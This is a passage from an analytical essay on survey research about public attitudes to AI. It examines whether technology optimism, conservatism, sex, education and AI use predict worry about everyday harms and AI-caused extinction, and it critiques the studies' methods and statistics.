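Only the second experiment, in which the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, gives any support to the distraction theory. The fall did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every outcome instead of one from each category. The headlines about extinction made people take extinction more seriously but did not reduce their concern about other harms.

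An essay on the LessWrong forum, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, cites this study in arguing that worries about AI generally go together. The study's evidence for that is weaker than its evidence that headlines about extinction don't distract people from immediate harms. In the first experiment, these headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm, about two-thirds as much as they raised ratings of existential harm. But in the third experiment, the increase in ratings of immediate harm was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

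The experiments also don't measure how closely the two worries are related among individuals. Both worries could come from years of distrusting technology, so the people most worried about jobs might also be the most worried about extinction, even if reading a few headlines doesn't change everyday worry.

One of the other groups could provide a better test of optimism, because reading five headlines about AI's benefits can make people slightly more optimistic about AI, at least briefly. If those participants then rated existential harm as less likely than the control group did, optimism about AI would have reduced the perceived risk of catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's article concentrates on distraction, but their data are public. Even a clear effect would concern optimism about AI, not about technology in general.

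In every group, participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact. As in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, some people may have given lower impact ratings to events they thought unlikely. Also, anyone who rated the impact of biased software at 9 could rate the end of humanity only one point higher.

### Which messages would make people act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make people take action, such as signing a petition. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations and want the public to press governments to reduce AI's risks. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages.

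Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced.

That explanation may be right, but the test doesn't measure how worried people were. A father terrified of extinction might still choose a message about children, because he thinks a petition could make chatbots safer for them but not do anything about a superintelligence. Some theme also had to come last, even if people found all six compelling.

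The format also means that the scores can't be used to test whether worries go together. Suppose a theme gains a point each time a respondent picks it as "most compelling" and loses one each time they pick it as "least compelling". Each respondent's six scores then add up to zero, so a higher score for one theme means a lower total for the other five. If the scores for all six themes have the same variance, the average correlation between them must be −1 ÷ 5 = −0.20, even if people who worry more about one theme also worry more about all the others.

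A single message could also distort a theme's result. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the wording, but three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction.

Other research by the same team suggests that enthusiasm for technology can go with concern about AI. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries to divide the public into 20 groups. They then picked out five groups that were more willing to take civic action and were more concerned about aspects of AI or had jobs more exposed to it. One of the five was the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who use AI avidly and trust it more than most people do. The researchers emphasise this group's views on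 jobs and social effects, so it is unclear whether its members fear extinction from AI.

### Likelihood and risk in a German survey

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* reports a German survey of 1,100 participants. Each participant separately rated a random 15 of 71 statements on how likely they were, how risky they were for the participant personally, how useful they were and how positive the participant felt about them. Scores run from −100 to 100.

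| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood | Personal risk |
|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | 69 | 36 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 18 | 49 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 |

People thought the destruction of humanity much less likely than self-driving cars, but slightly riskier. Across all 71 statements, perceived likelihood correlated at only 0.15 with perceived risk and 0.28 with perceived benefit, and neither correlation was statistically significant in the researchers' analysis. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*, describes this as little or no correlation. With only 71 statements, though, the true correlation between likelihood and risk could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.37.

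These figures compare statements, not people. Respondents who expected more of their 15 statements to come true saw somewhat more risk (a correlation of 0.21) and slightly more benefit (0.14). Both correlations are weak, so something that predicts how likely people think AI scenarios are may not predict how risky they find them. For example, if a survey found that technology optimists think extinction is unlikely, that would not show that they see less risk in it.

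The survey also measured technology readiness, the mix of optimism and familiarity that Lemay and colleagues studied. People with more of it saw somewhat less risk in AI (−0.15) and more benefit (0.23). When the researchers held age, gender and readiness for AI constant, the link with benefit shrank but remained significant, while the link with risk disappeared. Readiness for AI overlaps with general technology readiness, so holding it constant may have weakened both links. Still, general readiness again predicted hopes for AI better than fears.

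The risk score averages each person's ratings of 15 randomly selected statements, so it mostly reflects scenarios short of catastrophe. The raw data are public, but only about 230 people would have rated the statement about destroying humanity, and only about 46 of them would also have rated the one about destroying jobs. A better analysis would compare those 230 ratings with the same people's technology readiness. If the true correlation were −0.15, that analysis would have roughly a 63% chance of finding a statistically significant result.

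### From everyday worry to fear of catastrophe

Suppose that technology optimism has a correlation of −0.3 with everyday worry, and that everyday worry has a correlation of 0.5 with catastrophic worry. Both figures are invented, although the second is close to the average in Clearer Thinking's survey. If optimism is related to catastrophic worry only through everyday worry, the correlation between them is:

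−0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15

Even in this favourable case, optimism would explain only about 2% of the variation in catastrophic worry, compared with 9% of the variation in everyday worry.

The calculation assumes that among people who are equally worried about everyday harms, optimists fear catastrophe just as much as everyone else. The two starting correlations don't guarantee this. They only limit the third correlation to the following range:

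−0.15 ± √((1 − 0.3²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = −0.15 ± 0.83

The true correlation could therefore be anywhere from −0.98 to 0.68. Values near either end are implausible, but zero is not. For the correlation to be zero, optimists would have to be slightly more afraid of catastrophe than other people with the same level of everyday worry. Among people with the same level of worry, optimism and fear of catastrophe would have a correlation of about 0.18. That could happen if optimists' belief in the power of technology also makes an uncontrollable AI seem more plausible to them.

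## Technology optimism compared with other predictors

The last example used an invented correlation of −0.3 between technology optimism and everyday worry. Real surveys imply a correlation of about −0.15 when their results are put on a common scale. Several other characteristics predict attitudes to AI about as well as technology optimism does, and which is the strongest predictor depends on the outcome being predicted.

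### Putting the estimates on one scale

Standardising a coefficient requires the standard deviations of both the predictor and the outcome, and papers often omit one. Palm and colleagues report a coefficient of −0.17 for faith in science as a predictor of concern about AI, but they don't report the standard deviation for the faith in science question. With an estimated standard deviation of 1.42 for the concern score, the standardised coefficient would be −0.14 if the unreported standard deviation is 1.2 and −0.22 if it is 1.8.

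The partial correlation avoids this problem. It is the correlation between two answers after removing whatever the other predictors in the regression account for. It requires only the coefficient's t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error), the number of respondents n and the number of coefficients k:

partial correlation = t ÷ √(t² + n − k)

For faith in science and concern, t is −0.17 ÷ 0.03, or about −5.7. With 1,189 respondents and 12 coefficients, the partial correlation is:

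−5.7 ÷ √(5.7² + 1,177) = −0.16

Because the published standard error is rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from −0.14 to −0.20.

Rice and Wu coded respondents' opinions of AI as either "good" or "bad". When 65% choose "good", the standard deviation is √(0.65 × 0.35), or 0.48. The 6.8-percentage-point difference associated with one standard deviation of support for science is therefore 0.068 ÷ 0.48 = 0.14 standard deviations of opinion. The same calculation converts the results of Flanders and Nungsari. For Banerjee's analysis of the General Social Survey, a standard formula that assumes two equally large groups converts the odds ratio of 1.64 into a correlation.

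O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chart their path coefficients without printing the numbers, but the explained variance they report implies a rough ceiling on techno-skepticism's contribution. Adding all four values to the model raised the explained variance in perceived benefit to society by 15.2 percentage points. If techno-skepticism accounted for all of that increase, its contribution would correspond to a correlation of about 0.39, the square root of 0.152.

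In the table, a positive figure means a more favourable view of AI in the first four rows and more worry in the last four. All figures are approximate. "Raw" means nothing else is held constant.

| Outcome | Study | Predictor | Size of link | Strongest rival with a comparable figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI acceptance: support for developing AI | Palm and colleagues | Faith in science | 0.21 | Freedom for Silicon Valley, 0.35 |
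| AI-specific optimism: benefit to society | O’Shaughnessy and colleagues | Techno-skepticism | Shown only on a chart; at most about 0.4 in size | Shown only on a chart |
| Overall evaluation: good for society | Rice and Wu | Effect of science on society | 0.14 | Trust in institutions, 0.13 |
| Overall evaluation: good for humanity | Flanders and Nungsari | Optimism about science and technology | 0.29 in secular countries, 0.16 in mixed ones | None available |
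| Everyday harms: eight worries | Palm and colleagues | Faith in science | −0.16 | Precaution, 0.21 |
| Everyday harms: job losses | Banerjee | Technology makes life easier | −0.14 | None available |
| Catastrophic risk: extinction | Monmouth University, 2015 | Reliance on technology | −0.13 (raw) | Education, −0.21 (raw) |
| Catastrophic risk: fear of the singularity | Coelho and colleagues | Programming skills | −0.14 (raw) | Sex, 0.23 (raw) |

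A correlation of −0.16 is modest. If a sample were split in half by optimism and again by worry, 42% of the optimists would be in the more worried half, compared with 58% of everyone else. If optimism affected worry about catastrophe only through everyday worry, as in the last example, the correlation between optimism and worry about catastrophe would be −0.16 × 0.5, or −0.08.

No study in the table gives an adjusted association between general technology optimism and fear of extinction or loss of control. The two rows on catastrophic risk measure familiarity with technology, not optimism about it. The Monmouth figure also shrinks by roughly half after adjusting for education, and the figure from Coelho and colleagues, based on 159 people, could easily be due to chance.

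The strongest predictors that Palm and colleagues compared with technology optimism were views on freedom for Silicon Valley and on precaution. These are opinions about AI, so they are hard to separate from the outcomes. Among the other predictors, use of AI tools was the strongest for support, at 0.30, and faith in science was the strongest for concern.

### Sex, trust, education and AI use

Sex is the most consistent of the other predictors. Men were more favourable to AI than women in nearly every survey that reported the comparison, but the link with sex is usually weaker than the link with optimism. The link with sex is about 0.09 for both Rice and Wu's question and support for high-level machine intelligence in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, and 0.10 for Palm and colleagues' concern score. Fear of the singularity may be an exception, at 0.23, but that figure comes from a small sample.

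In Rice and Wu's data, trust in institutions predicted opinions of AI almost as well as views of science did. But Flanders and Nungsari point out that trust could work in two opposite ways. People may welcome AI because they trust governments and experts to manage it, or because they distrust officials and would prefer a machine. If both happen in the same country, the two effects partly cancel out, so the average link could look weak even if each effect is strong.

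Education predicted favourable views more reliably than it predicted low worry. In Palm and colleagues' data, education's partial correlation was about 0.12 with support for AI but only −0.04 with concern, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exception is Monmouth's 2015 poll, in which education predicted worry about extinction better than reliance on technology did. That poll is more than a decade old and gives only raw percentages.

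Age is not consistently linked to concern about AI catastrophe. Pew Research Center reported that younger adults were often more positive about AI in the survey that Rice and Wu analysed, but younger people worry more about extinction in some polls and older people do in others.

Using AI predicts support much better than it predicts low concern (0.30 against −0.09 in Palm and colleagues' data), and it may not predict low concern about catastrophe at all. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, frequent users of AI tools were more concerned about extinction than people who never used them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans who knew more about current AI were more willing to acknowledge the risks of advanced systems and more supportive of strong regulation. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so its surveys deserve some caution, but the finding fits Dreksler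 and colleagues' review of the literature, which concludes that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic but can also be more concerned about certain risks.

Weapons may be one of these. *Adopting AI* (2023) compared support for several kinds of autonomous system, and according to Palm and colleagues' summary, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more supportive of all of them except autonomous weapons. Someone who trusts AI to drive a car may not trust it to control a missile, perhaps because they know how AI systems fail.

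Religiosity is only modestly linked to attitudes toward AI. More religious people were less favourable to AI in Rice and Wu's data (−0.07) and more concerned in Palm and colleagues' (0.12), but Palm and colleagues found no detectable link between religiosity and support for developing AI. Risk aversion is harder to compare because O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' estimates for it also appear only on charts. Its link with support for AI ran in the opposite direction from that of techno-skepticism, so asking about caution in everyday life is not a substitute for asking about technology.

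### Conservatism and political party

In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) proposed a different predictor, political conservatism. They argued that conservatives tend to be more sensitive to threats and uncertainty, and that a task seems riskier when failure would have serious consequences. They therefore expected conservatives to be warier than liberals of AI that drives cars or diagnoses disease, but not of AI that recommends music.

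In their first study, 400 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated AI on scales from 0 to 100. These are the standardised coefficients for social conservatism, holding age, sex, income and education constant:

| Use of AI | Comfort with relying on it | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis and treatment | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| Driverless cars | −0.19 | 0.22 |
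| AI in general | −0.15 | 0.08 (not significant) |

These links are about as strong as those for technology optimism, but sex was as good a predictor in the same regressions. For comfort with AI in general, the partial correlation works out at −0.19 for being female and −0.15 for conservatism. For perceived risk in general, the figures are 0.14 and 0.08.

The last row is the most relevant to catastrophe because participants had read, before answering, that AI might become more intelligent than people, develop its own goals and hurt humans. Even so, conservatives didn't clearly see more risk in AI as a whole, although the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.18, so a modest link remains possible. Castelo and Ward suspect that the general question made people think of harmless uses, such as music recommendations, but that seems less likely for people who had just read this warning.

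Two further studies tested whether the stakes matter. In one, 417 people said how much they would trust AI with each of 27 tasks, from evaluating jokes to flying a plane. Conservatism predicted slightly less trust for the consequential tasks (−0.04) but not for the others (−0.01). The first figure is tiny, and its statistical significance is doubtful because the regression seems to have treated each person's 27 answers as if they came from 27 different people. Castelo and Ward say they included a fixed effect for each participant, which should account for the repeated answers, but it would also absorb all differences between people, making it impossible to estimate a coefficient for conservatism. They probably entered the participant's ID number as an ordinary variable.

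The other study is more convincing. Castelo and Ward randomly assigned 502 people to consider either a driverless car or a music recommender. People who were more conservative saw more risk in the car (0.27) but not in the recommender (0.04).

Later evidence gives little support to the idea that conservatives worry more about human extinction, which the theory seems to predict because no outcome is more consequential. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey, conservatives were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of its use in weapons and predictive policing, where mistakes can kill people or put them in prison. A system's purpose seems to matter as well as the stakes. In Clearer Thinking's 2025 survey, no measure of conservatism predicted overall concern about AI. Palm and colleagues found no significant party difference in concern or support.

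Castelo and Ward's results may differ from Palm and colleagues' partly because the regressions held different things constant. Palm and colleagues cite earlier research in which conservatives trusted scientists less. If some conservatives are wary of AI because they have low trust in science, comparing people with equal faith in science removes the political gap. Castelo and Ward had no question about science, so their conservatism coefficients would include any effect of that low trust. The two studies also measured politics differently, one by party and the other by conservatism, and a Republican can be socially liberal. Anyone with access to Palm and colleagues' data could help settle the matter by dropping the science question from the regression and checking whether a party gap appears.

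More recent evidence also points to a small political divide. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports that AI is not a polarised issue among American adults, as it did in 2022, although the parties differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Both findings can hold because a party difference in trust may have little effect on views of AI. If party had a correlation of 0.2 with trust in scientists, and trust had one of 0.2 with views of AI, the resulting correlation between party and views of AI would be only 0.04. However, the university used the same commercial panel as Palm and colleagues, so the two surveys may share biases. A finding about AI's risks and benefits in general also needn't apply to extinction.

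### What else could produce the link

A third factor, such as general anxiety, might make people both doubtful about technology and worried about AI. To produce all of Palm and colleagues' −0.16, anxiety would have to correlate at, for example, −0.4 with faith in science and 0.4 with concern, since −0.4 × 0.4 = −0.16. That is a lot to require of a single trait, but anxiety could easily account for part of the link. A survey that measured optimism, anxiety and worry in the same people could show how much. The p(doom) study comes closest because it measured neuroticism, but it covered affinity for technology instead of optimism.

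Rice and Wu provide the best test so far of whether trust explains the link between views of science and opinions of AI. They still found the link after controlling for trust in institutions, so trust doesn't explain all of it, at least for overall evaluations of AI. But their trust measure was a fairly crude average of five answers, and controlling for a noisy measure removes only part of trust's influence.

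Similar questions can also produce similar answers, because some people asked whether technology is dangerous and then whether AI is dangerous will in effect answer the same question twice. Average opinions suggest that people can tell the two subjects apart. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports a difference in the American public's views. But individuals' answers can still be correlated when the averages differ, because a person who is gloomy about science may be even gloomier about AI.

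A habit of choosing high numbers whatever the question is easier to check. On Palm and colleagues' printed scale, a high number meant that science creates new problems. The habit would therefore make people look both distrustful of science and concerned about AI, which would exaggerate the link between distrust and concern. It would also make them look supportive of AI, which would weaken the link between faith in science and support. If the habit were the main explanation, faith in science should predict concern better than it predicts support, but the partial correlation is stronger for support (0.21) than for concern (−0.16). This assumes that Palm and colleagues reversed the scale before their analysis, as they almost certainly did.

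The usual remedy is to word half the statements positively and half negatively, but this can cause other problems. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tried a mixed scale for individualism and egalitarianism in two small pilot surveys, the answers were too inconsistent to use. They also asked, before mentioning AI, whether the benefits of vaccines, nuclear power, genetically modified food, coal-burning power plants and synthetic biology outweigh the risks. A researcher could average these ratings into a measure of technology optimism that shares little wording with the techno-skepticism scale. If the average predicted views of AI about as well as that scale does, overlapping wording would be unlikely to explain the scale's link to those views. The researcher might have to leave out coal, since many people who like new technology dislike coal.

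Experience of AI may also change people's views of technology in general. Someone who has lost work to a chatbot could decide that science creates more problems than it solves, and someone whose doctor used AI to find a tumour could decide the opposite. This can't fully explain the link, which already existed in the winter of 2019–20, when Rice and Wu's respondents were interviewed and few people had knowingly used anything like ChatGPT. The effect may have become more important since. Palm and colleagues removed some of this influence by holding AI use constant, but people who have used the same tool may have had good or bad experiences with it. Surveys that asked the same people about technology before and after they began using AI would be much more informative.

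### Who joins online panels

Online panels probably include too few people who are uncomfortable with technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that their sample may differ from American adults in this respect, although the same survey platform generally gave results similar to those of probability samples in earlier research.

The most likely effect is to make the link look weaker than it is. If nearly everyone in a sample likes technology, optimism varies little, which weakens its correlation with worry. For example, if the correlation is −0.20 in the whole population but optimism varies only 80% as much in the panel, the panel would show a correlation of about −0.16.

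Selection into a survey panel can also create a correlation that doesn't exist in the population. Suppose half of a population are technology optimists, and half of both optimists and non-optimists worry about AI, so the correlation is zero. Only one in ten of the unworried non-optimists joins the panel, compared with one in five of everyone else. On the panel, half of the optimists worry about AI, compared with two-thirds of the non-optimists.

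| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists in the panel | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Non-optimists in the panel | 50 | 25 | 67% |

The panel now has a correlation of −0.17, about the same as the real estimate for concern. This is less likely than the first problem, because people usually join a panel before they know it will ask about AI. It could still happen if worried people are more willing than others to finish a survey once they see it is about AI.

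Measuring the bias would require asking identical questions of an online panel and of a probability sample that includes people who rarely go online. The existing surveys allow only a rough comparison. The estimate is −0.16 for everyday worries in Palm and colleagues' online panel and −0.14 for worry about jobs in the General Social Survey, which uses a probability sample. The similarity is reassuring, but the questions differ, the confidence interval for the second estimate runs from about −0.02 to −0.25, and Banerjee excluded people who never use the internet. Rice and Wu's estimate of 0.14, from telephone interviews, is similar in size but concerns a different outcome.

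Castelo and Ward's results are more exposed to this problem, since all five of their studies recruited participants through Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Conservatives who do paid tasks on these websites are presumably more comfortable with computers than most conservatives, so the political gap in the whole population could be larger than the gap in these studies.

### Whether optimism changes worry

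All the figures in the table come from surveys that questioned each person only once, so they can't show whether optimism reduces worry, worry reduces optimism, or both. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that values influence views of AI but did not test the reverse.

Some of the studies included experiments, but these changed what people read about AI or whether they talked to a chatbot. In Castelo and Ward's last two studies, which are typical, people read arguments for using AI in health care based either on fairness or on values that conservatives are thought to hold more strongly, such as purity and patriotism. Neither version made conservatives more supportive than the other did. In the first experiment, the purity argument left liberals less supportive than the fairness argument did, so the wording had some effect, though not the intended one. These experiments show that opinions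 of AI can be hard to change, but they don't show how becoming more optimistic about technology in general would affect those opinions.

A direct test would randomly assign people to read about, for example, the eradication of smallpox or the harm done by leaded petrol, with no mention of AI. It would check whether their view of technology had changed, then ask how likely they think extinction or loss of control is. But if the reading raised optimism by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of optimism reduced worry by 0.16 standard deviations, the groups would differ in worry by only 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

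A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, could test whether optimism affects worry or the reverse without having to change anyone's attitudes. If optimism reduces worry, then among people who start out equally worried, the more optimistic should become less worried than the others over the next year. If worry reduces optimism, the most worried people should become less optimistic about technology. Both effects could occur, and an event such as a serious AI accident could also change optimism and worry together. The direction of influence has not been tested in the surveys compared here.
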